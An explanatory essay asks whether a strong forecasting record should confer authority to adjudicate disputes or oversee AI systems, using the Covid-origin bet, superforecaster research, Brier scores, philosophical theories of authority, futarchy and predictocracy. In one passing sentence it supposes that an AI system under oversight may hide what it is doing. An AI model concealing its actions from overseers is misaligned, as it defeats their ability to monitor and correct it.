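# Should predictive accuracy confer authority over adjudication and oversight decisions?

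## What it would mean for accuracy to confer authority

Some people predict world events much better than others, and researchers can identify them by scoring large numbers of forecasts against what later happened. Forecasting skill here means assigning probabilities to future events more accurately than luck can explain. Because the skill is uncommon and anyone can check a forecaster's record, it has come to look like a possible qualification for power. Under such a proposal, good forecasters, human or artificial, would rule on disputed facts, choose public policies or oversee AI systems. Whether a forecasting record can justify such power depends partly on evidence and partly on legal and political philosophy.

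The dispute over Covid-19's origin is a good test case. Saar Wilf, an entrepreneur whose Rootclaim project applies probability theory to contested questions, had concluded that the virus escaped from a laboratory and offered to bet $100,000 on it. Peter Miller, a self-described physics student, programmer and mountaineer, took the other side. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, a blogger's long account of the contest, explains that they agreed to let two judges decide because no future event was likely to reveal the answer. The judges were Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. After three long sessions of argument, both judges separately decided in favor of Miller, who won the bet.

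Suppose that Wilf and Miller had instead offered the decision to one forecaster with an outstanding record on elections, wars and epidemics. Between December 2023 and February 2024, the forecasting firm Good Judgment asked 54 of its "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, where Covid-19 came from. The firm's report, *Superforecasting the Origins of the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2024), says the group gave 74% to a natural origin, 25% to a research accident and 1% to anything else. But after ten weeks of discussion, ten of the 54 still thought an accident was the most likely explanation. If Wilf and Miller had picked one of the 54 at random, they would have had almost a one-in-five chance of getting someone who leaned Wilf's way and had the same credentials as the rest. What would justify giving any of them the power to decide?

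### Measuring accuracy

Forecasters' credentials come from their scores, so it matters what the scores measure. Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities on days when it rains than on days when it doesn't, which researchers call discrimination. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) treats calibration and discrimination as two facets of accuracy.

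The usual measure, the Brier score, reflects both. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the formula as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event fails to happen, the same forecast scores 0.64. Always saying 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a natural mark for knowing nothing. (Some researchers double the figure, so that constant 50% forecasts score 0.5.)

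A forecaster cannot expect to gain by exaggerating. Someone who believes that an event has probability p, and reports f, expects a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². This simplifies to p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. For example, someone who believes the probability is 80% expects a score of 0.16 if they report 80%, and 0.20 if they report 100%.

The Brier score also depends on how predictable the events are, because the term p(1 − p) remains however good the forecaster is. Even someone who knows the exact chances should expect a score of 0.16 on events with an 80% chance, and less than 0.05 on events with a 95% chance. A mediocre forecaster who says "90%" about events with a 95% chance expects 0.05, and so will look better than a flawless forecaster working on the 80% events. As *Can you cheat the Brier score?* (2018) points out, comparing Brier scores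 therefore assumes that all forecasters predict the same events.

When forecasters answer different questions, researchers adjust their scores. One simple method compares each score with the average of everyone who answered that question. In *An IRT forecasting model*, Budescu, Lewis and colleagues use a technique from educational testing that accounts for how hard each question was and how well it separated strong forecasters from weak ones. Such corrections help, but they leave some guesswork when two groups have answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes this criticism of a public leaderboard on which AI systems and superforecasters answered different sets. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the point is sound. Scores are also of limited use in judging the Covid bet, because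 no adjustment for difficulty can score an answer to a question that has no known outcome.

### Who the superforecasters are

The word "superforecaster" comes from a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed in four yearly tournaments, on questions such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania, won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how the project ranked thousands of volunteers by accuracy at the end of each year, named the top 2% superforecasters and grouped them into elite teams.

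In the second year, the first year's leaders stayed accurate across hundreds of questions. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have drifted back towards the average. This is good evidence of skill, although the leaders had also been given a title and stimulating colleagues on elite teams, which could have helped them. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) claims only that the accuracy was due "at least in part" to skill. It also describes superforecasters as super-generalists, since the tournaments covered too many topics for anyone to master, and reports that they matched or beat other groups on laboratory reasoning tasks.

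Good Judgment now also recruits from its public forecasting site and describes its professionals as the top 1–2% of more than 100,000 forecasters. The title still certifies performance on questions that have a deadline and an agreed way of telling what happened, and Wilf and Miller's question had neither.

### How deciding differs from forecasting

Adjudication means settling a dispute between parties by a binding decision under a standard that applies to them. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller's *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) adds that the parties must have an assured opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. On Fuller's account, even an impartial judge at a livestock fair does not adjudicate, because the job does not include hearing the farmers' arguments. An oversight decision is a decision, often made without a hearing, to approve, block, flag, penalise or escalate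 what another person or system does. Examples include a compliance officer freezing a bank transfer and a monitoring program stopping an AI agent from deleting files.

Adjudication and oversight differ from forecasting in that the correct answer may never become known. Whether a president will leave office by December is known by January. Disputes about the past are sometimes settled later, as when DNA evidence turns up after a murder trial, but nobody can count on that. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Did COVID-19 originate in a lab in Wuhan, China?* (2021), the organisers did not score forecasters' answers about the virus's origin. They instead scored a companion question about what the crowd's consensus would be. Oversight has a similar problem because once a monitor blocks an action, no one sees what the action would have done.

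Litigants also work to change what the judge thinks, whereas a government has little reason to care what a tournament volunteer thinks of its chances of survival. After losing, Wilf complained that Miller was such an extraordinary debater that the performance could have obscured the evidence. Superforecasters can be influenced by this kind of input too. When the client who had commissioned the Covid survey sent them questions and a reading list covering both hypotheses, their estimate for natural origin fell from 73% to 67% within days, then climbed back. That may have been a sensible response to new material, but a party to a lawsuit would choose a less balanced reading list, and a person or AI system under oversight may have reason to hide what it is doing.

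A Brier score does not take a forecaster's reasons into account, so a lucky hunch and a month of analysis that both end at 80% earn the same score. Fuller held that a decision produced by reasoned argument must itself "meet the test of reason", because otherwise the parties' right to argue would be a farce. Stansifer's verdict ran to 30,000 words and van Treuren's to 10,000. Both included a probability calculation, and both judges expressed doubts about how much the calculation was worth. Superforecasters write explanations too, and the 54 posted more than 750 comments on the Covid question, but their standing as forecasters does not depend on these explanations. Oversight decisions differ in whether they come with reasons. A spam filter blocks messages without explanation, while a regulator who refuses a licence usually has to say why.

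Finally, a decision is binding. The judges' verdict determined who got $100,000, which was a large part of what Miller owned, whereas the superforecasters' 74% estimate had no effect on the money. Making a binding decision from a probability requires a threshold. A 74% probability of natural origin meets the civil-court standard of "more likely than not" but falls well short of "beyond reasonable doubt". Choosing between those standards means deciding which mistake is worse, and a Brier score doesn't measure whether a forecaster is good at that.

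### Two kinds of authority

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a doctor, whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something, whereas a practical authority's directives are reasons to act. The first kind is often called epistemic authority, which Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, traces to a person's favourable relation to goods such as true belief and knowledge. A doctor can have full epistemic authority but no right to operate on a patient who refuses.

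Practical authority is a standing to make decisions that bind others, and from here on "authority" without an adjective means practical authority. The bet shows that such decisions can bind someone who disagrees with them. Wilf owed Miller the money because both had accepted the judges beforehand, but he did not have to agree with the judges, and he went on arguing that they had got the mathematics wrong. The superforecasters had no such authority. Their 74% gives an outsider some reason to lean towards natural origin, but nobody owes anyone money because of it.

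A good forecasting record confers epistemic authority, at least on questions like those in the record. The dispute is about whether practical authority follows from epistemic authority, an inference that requires five claims.

1. The record shows skill. The forecaster's scores reflect ability, and luck or an easy set of questions does not explain them.
2. The skill carries over to disputed facts. Someone who is good at predicting elections is also good at working out who signed a document, or how an epidemic began.
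3. Being right about the facts is enough for a right verdict. Nothing else that a decision requires, such as interpreting a rule or choosing a standard of proof, calls for a different ability.
4. Whoever decides best is entitled to decide. The parties' consent, a vote or a lawful appointment is unnecessary.
5. The accuracy survives once power is attached to it. The forecaster stays as good when people have reasons to flatter, mislead, bribe or imitate the person who decides.

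These claims need different kinds of support. Scores and experiments can test the first, second and fifth. The third depends on what a verdict is, and the fourth is a moral claim that data about forecasters cannot establish, however much there is. Strong evidence for one claim does little to support the others. A superforecaster's flawless twenty-year record, for example, would establish the first beyond doubt without supporting the fourth.

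Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, already relies on part of this chain. It uses a system called UMA to declare how each bet came out. Under UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, an account qualifies to propose outcomes if it has made at least five proposals in the past six months and more than 95% of them were accurate. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with the month before. This is the operator's own comparison and has no control group, but it fits the first claim. The arrangement hardly needs the second claim, because the accounts keep doing the task on which they built their records. It doesn't depend on the fourth claim either, because a good record only gives an account the right to propose an outcome. Anyone may challenge the proposal, and holders of UMA's tokens make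 the final ruling.

UMA's rules also contain a hint about the fifth claim. The operators remove accounts that time their proposals by watching other people's pending transactions, a precaution that makes sense only if a place on the list is worth gaming the rules for. RAND's organisers similarly admitted that forecasters could raise their scores by answering the unscored question in a pair dishonestly, and asked them not to. In both cases the stakes were much smaller than those of a court judgment or a decision to shut down an AI system.

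The main positions differ over which of the five claims fails. People who would give decisions to those with the best predictive record think all five can hold, at least for some decisions. The best-known relative of their view is epistocracy, a political system that gives more power to those who know more. Others can accept every claim about the forecaster's ability but reject the fourth claim, because they think knowing best does not entitle anyone to rule. Others reject the third claim because they regard judging as a different activity from predicting. Those who would consult accurate forecasters without giving them power need only the first claim and as much of the second as the evidence supports. The fifth still applies to them in a weaker form, since people also have reason to mislead an adviser whose advice is usually followed.

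## The case for giving decisions to those with the best record

The idea that knowledge qualifies a person to rule is much older than forecasting tournaments. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012) begins with Plato's *Republic*. Plato held that questions about how to run a state have true answers, but that most people cannot acquire the wisdom to find them and may follow leaders whose only talent is manipulation. In his ideal state, therefore, only philosophers have political authority. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill also doubted ordinary people's grasp of politics but wanted almost everyone to have some share in power. He proposed extra votes for people with higher education, assuming that their political views would be better than average.

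Lippert-Rasmussen sets out the argument behind such schemes, which is that political questions have correct answers, some people know those answers better than others, and those people should have authority over the rest. A community could accept this and still divide authority by subject instead of letting a small group rule over everything. For example, it could give judges' votes more weight on criminal justice and teachers' votes more weight on schools. It could also give power to a group whose members reason well together, even if none of them is outstanding alone. Forecasting would suit either arrangement, since researchers can score people by subject and can score teams as well as individuals. Robin Hanson's proposal, futarchy, would go further by letting traders in prediction markets choose policies.

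### A defendant's claim to a competent jury

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the political philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) imagines three juries that all convict the defendant. The first pays no attention to the trial. The second follows some of the evidence but convicts because of wishful thinking and conspiracy theories. The third is made up of Christians who convict the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that none of these verdicts binds the defendant, and that a government that knows how the jury reached its verdict may not enforce it.

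Brennan explains this with a "competence principle", which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, because of a decision that incompetent or morally unreasonable people made, or that competent people made in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Brennan argues that careless deciders expose others to undue risk, like a physician who prescribes whatever drug a witchdoctor reads in a bowl of alphabet soup. The physician has wronged the patient even if the drug turns out to be the right one.

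Brennan then extends the argument from juries to governments, which also impose their decisions by force and can ruin lives. Citizens can therefore demand competence from police officers, judges, central bankers and politicians. Voters choose the politicians, and if most voters choose at random or out of racism, they impose a ruler without adequate grounds on children, foreign residents and better-informed voters. A single vote almost never changes the result, but Brennan replies that a jury's verdict against a black defendant would lose its authority if some of the jurors turned out to be rabid racists. He concludes that universal suffrage is unjust and that a voting exam, similar to a driving test, would be less unjust.

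Brennan calls the principle a necessary condition for holding power, "but not sufficient". It gives a reason to keep incompetent people out of power, so he avoids the objection from another philosopher, David Estlund, that expertise does not make anyone the boss.

Brennan's analogy with juries is weakest for voters, where Brennan most needs it. A court can question twelve jurors at little expense, but testing millions of voters would be expensive and would tempt every political party to cheat. The analogy works better for arbitrators, official fact-finders and people who oversee AI systems, because there are few of them and each makes many decisions. But Brennan's principle also counts against relying on a record alone. Brennan imagines a jury that decides many cases well and one badly, and says that its other verdicts don't answer the complaint of the defendant in the bad case. The losing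 party would have the same complaint against a superforecaster who glanced at the file and guessed, however good the forecaster's scores.

The economist Bryan Caplan makes a bolder claim that Brennan avoids. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, from a 2006 Cato Unbound exchange with Estlund, Caplan thinks "because I know best" is a far more satisfactory answer to "What makes you boss?" than "because there are more of us", when both are true. He had already argued that voters' beliefs about economics are systematically biased, and he asked how wrong a majority could be before Estlund would deny it power.

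The word "accurately" makes Caplan's claim hard to apply, because every would-be ruler claims to know best, whereas anyone can count a majority. Outsiders could at least check a public forecasting record, so Caplan's argument is more persuasive for proven forecasters than for philosophers or economists in general. Even so, one answer can be better than another without being good enough. In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan later praised Brennan's more modest argument as clearer and more convincing than his own.

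### Authority as a service

Neither Brennan nor Caplan explains in detail how being right could put other people under an obligation. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers an explanation in *The Problem of Authority*, where he asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He defends the service conception of authority, which centres on the normal justification thesis. According to this thesis, the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person would comply better with the reasons they already have by treating the first person's directives as binding than by following their own judgment.

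Suppose the people in a valley have good reason to leave when a flood is coming and to stay when it isn't. A typical villager makes the right choice 70% of the time, and a forecaster makes it 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 34 of every 100 occasions, and the forecaster will be right on 27 of those. A villager who obeys only when the forecaster's order seems sensible will still be right only 70% of the time, while one who always obeys will be right 90% of the time. For this reason, Raz thinks an authority's directives should replace the subject's own judgment. A villager who treats them as one more opinion to weigh may lose much of the benefit.

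The thesis can also apply to a lawsuit in which two companies disagree about whether a shipment was already damaged when it arrived. Whichever company is in the wrong already has a reason to pay. If a proven forecaster could identify that company more often than the two companies or the local court could, both companies would more often do what they ought to do by accepting the forecaster's ruling, even if they had not agreed to it in advance. This is probably the best argument that a good record confers a right to decide.

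This argument has gaps. The thesis compares the results of following directives, and a record of good forecasts is only indirect evidence of those results. The valley forecaster might predict water levels very well but give too little weight to the livestock that villagers leave behind, and so issue worse orders than the villagers would give themselves. Authority of this kind also varies from person to person. A man who clearly remembers signing a contract has nothing to learn from a forecaster about whether he signed it, yet a court has to bind him as well as the other party. Raz also excludes decisions that are more important to make for oneself than to make correctly, presumably including whom to marry.

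The philosopher Stephen Darwall rejects the inference. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), he argues that Raz's thesis supplies "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. The villagers may be wise to do what the forecaster tells them, but that does not obviously give the forecaster a right to demand it.

### Why a record is an attractive credential

If the wise should decide, other people need a way to recognise them. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and considers five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

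The novice can listen to the experts' arguments, but will often be unable to check the technical premises and may mistake polish for knowledge. (Wilf made this kind of complaint about Miller's debating skill.) The novice can also look at formal credentials and other assessments by people in the field, but these depend on the judgment of the people who give them. Evidence of bias is often easier to find, though both experts often have something to gain. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

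Counting how many other experts agree can be misleading, because some may only be repeating others. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to endorse a theory if it is true as if it is false. If a second, equally reliable expert reaches the same view independently, their agreement is 4 × 4 = 16 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. If the second expert simply repeats the first, the figure stays at four. Goldman shows that the same holds for any number of blind followers.

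Goldman thinks past track records may be the novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. His example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Almost nobody today can tell whether it is true without special training, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to look up and see. A person who is repeatedly right about statements like this must have knowledge or a method that others lack, and the novice can work this out without learning any astronomy. Experts who have proved themselves can then vouch for others whose records are harder to check.

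Goldman admits that track records do not help jurors much, since jurors cannot leave the courtroom to investigate an expert witness's record. Forecasting tournaments partly solve this problem, because a court could look up the results before appointing anyone.

Goldman's novice has to trust a method without understanding it, and research on clinical judgment suggests that this is often reasonable. Since the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected comparisons between experienced clinicians and simple formulas. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish the two by how they combine information. A clinician informally weighs a patient's interviews, history and test results, perhaps after discussing the case with colleagues. The mechanical method puts such data into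 an equation or another fixed procedure, which gives the same answer whoever applies it.

Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about human health and behaviour with mechanical ones. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two methods were about equally accurate. Mechanical prediction kept its advantage across different kinds of task and data, even against more experienced clinicians.

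These results count against choosing decision-makers by their qualifications. The clinicians had degrees, experience and professional standing, while the formulas had only a track record. But the studies only compare ways of combining information that someone has already collected, on questions where the prediction can be checked against a known answer. They don't show that a formula could run a hospital or decide whether to commit a patient against their will. Building a formula also takes many past cases with known outcomes, and while psychologists have thousands of former patients to draw on, nobody has records of thousands of epidemics with known origins.

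### Whether a forecasting test would be a better filter

Mill would select people by their schooling, and Brennan by an exam on basic social science and facts about the candidates, rather than by their forecasts. Brennan concedes that nobody knows whether the voters who passed his exam would choose better governments, and he suggests that one American state try it first. The argument for giving decisions to those with the best record is weakest here, because the best-known case for rule by the knowledgeable uses a different measure of knowledge.

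A forecasting test has some clear advantages over schooling and exams. Schooling shows that someone once satisfied a teacher, and an exam shows that they know what the examiner considers important. Forecasts show whether a person can use what they know to answer new questions correctly, which Goldman regards as part of what makes someone an expert. Forecasts are also scored against what actually happens. Brennan worries that political parties and interest groups would fight to control the agency that wrote the voting exam. They could fight over the choice of forecasting questions too, but they would find it harder to change the answers, such as who won an election. Brennan also says that an exam becomes less objectionable when there is better evidence that it separates competent people from incompetent ones, and a large set of scored forecasts provides such evidence.

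Forecasting would also catch some biases that schooling misses. According to Lippert-Rasmussen, Estlund objected to Mill's scheme because educated people tend to be richer, and the prejudices of the rich might cancel out the benefits of education. A prejudice that makes people overrate their own party's chances would lower their tournament score, but a prejudice about whose interests matter would not. The Christian jurors who convict a Muslim for his religion could be excellent at predicting elections. A reader commenting on *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* makes the related point that voters may know which policy is best for society and still vote for the one that is best for themselves. Brennan's exam would not catch these people either, although his principle demands moral reasonableness as well as knowledge.

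Another of Brennan's examples shows a different problem. Sally knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever and reasonable sister supports one of them. Brennan suggests that this may be enough to make Sally a competent voter, although she would fail the exam. In a forecasting test, she could copy her sister's answers and earn the same score. Her score would be fair if she could always ask her sister. But if Sally became a judge and had to decide cases alone, her record would be no evidence of how well she would do.

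Forecasting tests also need many questions. Someone who answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly has about a one-in-four chance of getting at least 14 out of 20 right, which would make them look like someone who is right 70% of the time. With 100 questions, the chance of getting at least 70 right falls to about one in forty. Scoring that many forecasts may take months or years, because the events have to happen first. A government could test a few hundred candidates for posts as arbitrators or AI overseers this way, but it could hardly test a whole electorate.

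The choice of questions matters as much as their number. Brennan wants voters to know some social science to judge what a candidate's policies would do. A person can forecast elections very well from polls and past results without knowing how a tariff affects prices. For a vote on tariffs, an economics exam might be the better filter, unless the forecasting questions were about the effects of earlier tariffs. A forecasting test for arbitrators would also need questions much closer to their work than most tournament questions are.

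Tournaments rank forecasters, but Brennan's principle supports only a minimum standard. It gives a good reason to turn away a candidate for a fact-finding post who scores worse over several hundred questions than someone who always answers 50%, but no reason to prefer a Brier score of 0.12 to one of 0.15 if both candidates are competent. Caplan's and Raz's arguments would favour the better scorer only if a lead of 0.03 on questions about elections and wars also meant better rulings on contracts and crimes.

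## Deciding by prediction market: futarchy and predictocracy

Appointing people with good forecasting records requires someone to set the questions, keep the scores and choose the winners. In a prediction market, trading replaces some of this work. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 58 cents implies a chance of about 58%. Money moves from traders who are often wrong to those who are often right, who can then bet more. Two proposals would use such prices to make public decisions. Under futarchy, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000, a policy becomes law if traders expect it to raise national welfare. Under predictocracy, which the law professor Michael Abramowicz set out in a book of that name, traders forecast how someone will later judge a question, and their forecast becomes the decision.

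### How futarchy works

Hanson's short manifesto *Futarchy* proposes dividing government between politicians and traders. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which might combine GDP with health, leisure, happiness and the state of the environment, and supervise its measurement. When someone proposes a policy, traders bet on future welfare in a "pass" market, where bets count only if the policy passes, and a "fail" market, where they count only if it fails. If the price in the pass market is clearly higher, the policy becomes law, and the organisers cancel every trade in the fail market and return the money.

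Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 100 and each contract pays $1 per point. Contracts cost $63 in the pass market for a carbon tax and $60 in the fail market, so traders expect the tax to add three points. The tax becomes law, and people who bought at $63 may wait years to learn the result. If welfare turns out to be 66, they make $3 on each contract.

Hanson thinks that poor countries are poor largely because they adopt bad policies more often, and that some people usually understood beforehand why those policies were bad. But he would not put these experts in charge, because they might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the people who knew most. Traders have no permanent authority. Anyone who notices that a price is wrong can make money by correcting it, and people who overrate their own knowledge lose money until they stop. Hanson also calls futarchy ideologically neutral,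 since it could lead to socialism or to a minimal state, depending on what voters want and what traders think would achieve it.

Markets have a good record on ordinary forecasts. Allensworth (2009), in *Prediction Markets and Law*, reports that in the week before US presidential elections from 1988 to 2000, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets came within 1.5 percentage points of the vote, while polls missed by more than 1.9. At Hewlett-Packard, internal markets beat the official sales forecasts three quarters of the time. Markets have also failed, as in May 2003, when traders gave a nearly 80% chance that the United States would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq by September. In all these cases, traders were forecasting events that nobody planned to decide based on the market price. Under futarchy, traders would have to forecast what a policy would do, which is harder.

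### Why a helpful bill can look harmful

Futarchy compares welfare if a bill passes with welfare if it fails, and the difference may have little to do with the bill. The blogger Scott Alexander explains the problem with an election. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that a bad economy may help the Democrats win and then persist after they take office. Someone who expects a weak economy after a Democratic victory need not think that the Democrats would cause it. (AI forecasters have their own trouble here, having done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier.)

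The same problem can arise with a bill. Suppose a good and a bad economy are equally likely, and legislators will know which one is coming when they vote on a relief bill. They pass it with probability 80% in the bad economy and 20% in the good one. Without the bill, welfare is 40 in the bad economy and 80 in the good one, and the bill adds 5 in either.

| Economy | Bill | Probability | Welfare |
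|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Passes | 40% | 45 |
| Bad | Fails | 10% | 40 |
| Good | Passes | 10% | 85 |
| Good | Fails | 40% | 80 |

If the bill passes, there is an 80% chance that the economy is bad, so expected welfare is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 85 = 53. If it fails, there is an 80% chance that the economy is good, so expected welfare is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 80 = 72. Judging by the market, the bill seems to lower welfare by 19 points, although it would raise welfare by 5 points whether the economy is good or bad.

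The traders have priced these contracts correctly at 53 and 72, but the gap between the prices is not the effect of the bill. Statisticians distinguish the chance of an outcome given that something happens, written P(A | B), from its chance if someone makes that thing happen, written P(A | do(B)). If a coin toss decided the fate of the bill, traders could infer nothing about the economy from its passing. The prices would then be 65 and 60, and the difference would be the bill's effect.

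Hanson has long acknowledged this problem, which he calls decision selection bias. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he imagines a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. The board knows what the shares would be worth either way, while traders know only the range of possibilities. Prices can then favour keeping the executive even when traders, given what they know, should prefer dismissal. Hanson chose the numbers to produce a worst case, and says most other versions of the example cause no such error. But results from variants of this example are weak evidence about politics, where governments often adopt emergency measures because they expect trouble.

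### When the price itself decides

Hanson's main remedy is to take the decision away from people who know more than the traders. If prices alone determined whether the relief bill passed, its passing could not reveal what legislators secretly knew. If all traders also had the same information, the prices would be 65 and 60, and the bill would become law.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that this isn't enough. Dynomight imagines an organiser who will flip whichever of two coins has the more expensive contracts. Contracts on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads, and the organiser refunds all trades on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that the side is heads. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader may do better by paying more for contracts on coin B. If other traders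 discover that B always lands tails, the price of its contracts will collapse and the trader will get a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, the contract will pay $1.

Someone tried this with a real market and revealed the truth about coin B 24 hours before trading closed. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that traders bid B far above A before the announcement, as Dynomight had predicted. The final choice was still sound, because by then everyone knew which way B would land. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which the organiser is equally likely each day to end trading or to reveal the truth about coin B, so the decision may come before the truth is known.

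In that version, a fair price for coin B is about 74 cents. If the decision comes first, the contract is worth 59 cents. If the announcement comes first, there is a 59% chance of receiving $1 and a 41% chance of a 74-cent refund. The average is 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.74), or about 0.74. Coin B therefore trades above coin A, and half the time the organiser flips it without knowing which way it will land. The loss is only one percentage point here, but a trick coin with a 45% chance of heads would also trade above coin A, at about 62 cents.

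Hanson agrees that such prices are misleading, but he attributes the bias to decisions that depend on information arriving after traders set the price. He would announce the time of the decision in advance, read the prices at that time and let officials with inside knowledge trade beforehand. If nobody knew when the decision would be needed, he would hold a new market at each possible time and include "wait" among the options.

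A reader of Dynomight's post offers another defence. A trader whose own bid would tip the choice to coin B cannot assume that someone else has learned something good about B, and so should bid only if B looks better on the merits. Dynomight accepts this for a trader who knows that no one will bid afterwards, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last second. Making the decision follow the price can therefore remove the flaw, but only if the timing is also handled carefully.

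Refunds create a related problem that good timing does not solve. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises a result by the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm, who showed that in some decision markets a fully informed trader with no stake in the outcome can profit by causing a worse choice. Suppose a city will build whichever of two bridges has the better market odds of opening on time, and will refund all bets on the other. The northern bridge trades at 60%, which is correct. The southern bridge trades at 30%, but one trader knows that its true chance is 55%. If the trader only bets the southern price up to 55%, the city will build the northern bridge and refund those bets. So just before the market closes, the trader also bets against the northern bridge until its price falls to 50%. The city then builds the southern bridge and refunds the bets against the northern one, leaving the trader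 with an expected profit on the southern bets.

### Making some decisions at random

The trader's trick would be risky if the city sometimes built the bridge with the lower price. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes this solution, in which every option has some chance of being chosen and payments take those chances into account. The paper adds that the best-looking option can still have by far the highest chance, but the city must sometimes build a bridge it expects to be worse. To avoid this, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes paying forecasters according to an observable stand-in for each option's results, so that their pay doesn't depend on which option is chosen, though this works only where a good stand-in exists.

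Hanson suggests a less demanding remedy, which is to randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that a futarchy would otherwise accept. In the relief-bill example, this would hardly help by itself, because the fail price would fall only from 72 to about 71. A reader asks whether the market would need to be conditional on the random rejection, and the example shows why that matters. If lawmakers wanted to pass the bill but it was randomly rejected, expected welfare would be 48, compared with 53 if it passed, and the difference is exactly the 5 points that the bill adds.

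*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes cancelling 99.9% of markets, after using their prices freely, and choosing policies at random to settle the rest. Traders would then bet only on what each policy causes. They would also need much larger rewards, because their research would usually earn them nothing. The post suggests that an organiser could offer $10 million instead of $10,000 and buy insurance against the one-in-a-thousand chance of paying it. Commenters object that somebody would still have to set the money aside, and that a manipulator would also get a refund 99.9% of the time. The author replies that honest traders would have a thousand times as much to gain from betting against the manipulator. Manipulation might still appeal to a company willing to risk bankruptcy for a government contract.

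### Predictocracy

Abramowicz prefers a "normative market", in which traders forecast a value judgment and don't have to compare two possible worlds. He explains how a group could make decisions with one in *Michael Abramowicz, Guest-Blogging* (2008), a week of posts on a law blog.

1. Traders forecast what a later evaluator would decide about a question, such as whether to approve a building permit.
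2. The group adopts their forecast as its decision.
3. The organisers draw a random number that gives the case a one-in-ten chance of evaluation. If the case isn't selected, they return all the money.
4. If it is selected, they choose an evaluator at random from a large pool. The evaluator hears detailed arguments, perhaps years later, and explains what the decision should have been.
5. That judgment determines who wins the bets. It does not change the original decision.

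Most of these trades are also refunded, but this does not cause the distortion in the relief-bill example. A random number determines whether a bet counts, so whether it counts is unrelated to the economy or the merits of the permit.

Abramowicz expects traders' forecast to reflect the average view of the pool, because they don't know who the evaluator will be, so one foolish evaluator would do little harm. He also thinks futarchy is unsuited to small decisions. If a company's shares have a forecast price of $30.01 with a new factory and $30.00 without it, the one-cent difference may be noise. A building permit would have even less effect on national welfare, and traders would have little reason to study it.

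In *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, Hanson replies that a futarchy could hand small decisions to another system, so the two designs should compete on the largest ones, where he expects predictocracy to do worse. In a predictocratic legislature, traders would forecast the verdicts of future legislators, who would still be trying to please misinformed voters. Traders might know that a tariff had made people poorer and still bet that legislators would approve of it. Abramowicz grants that these evaluators could make such errors, but points out that legislators could also define welfare badly under futarchy. He imagines a policy that one market predicts will raise measured welfare and another predicts people will regret. Hanson would suspect the evaluators had missed a benefit, while Abramowicz would suspect the official measure had left something out.

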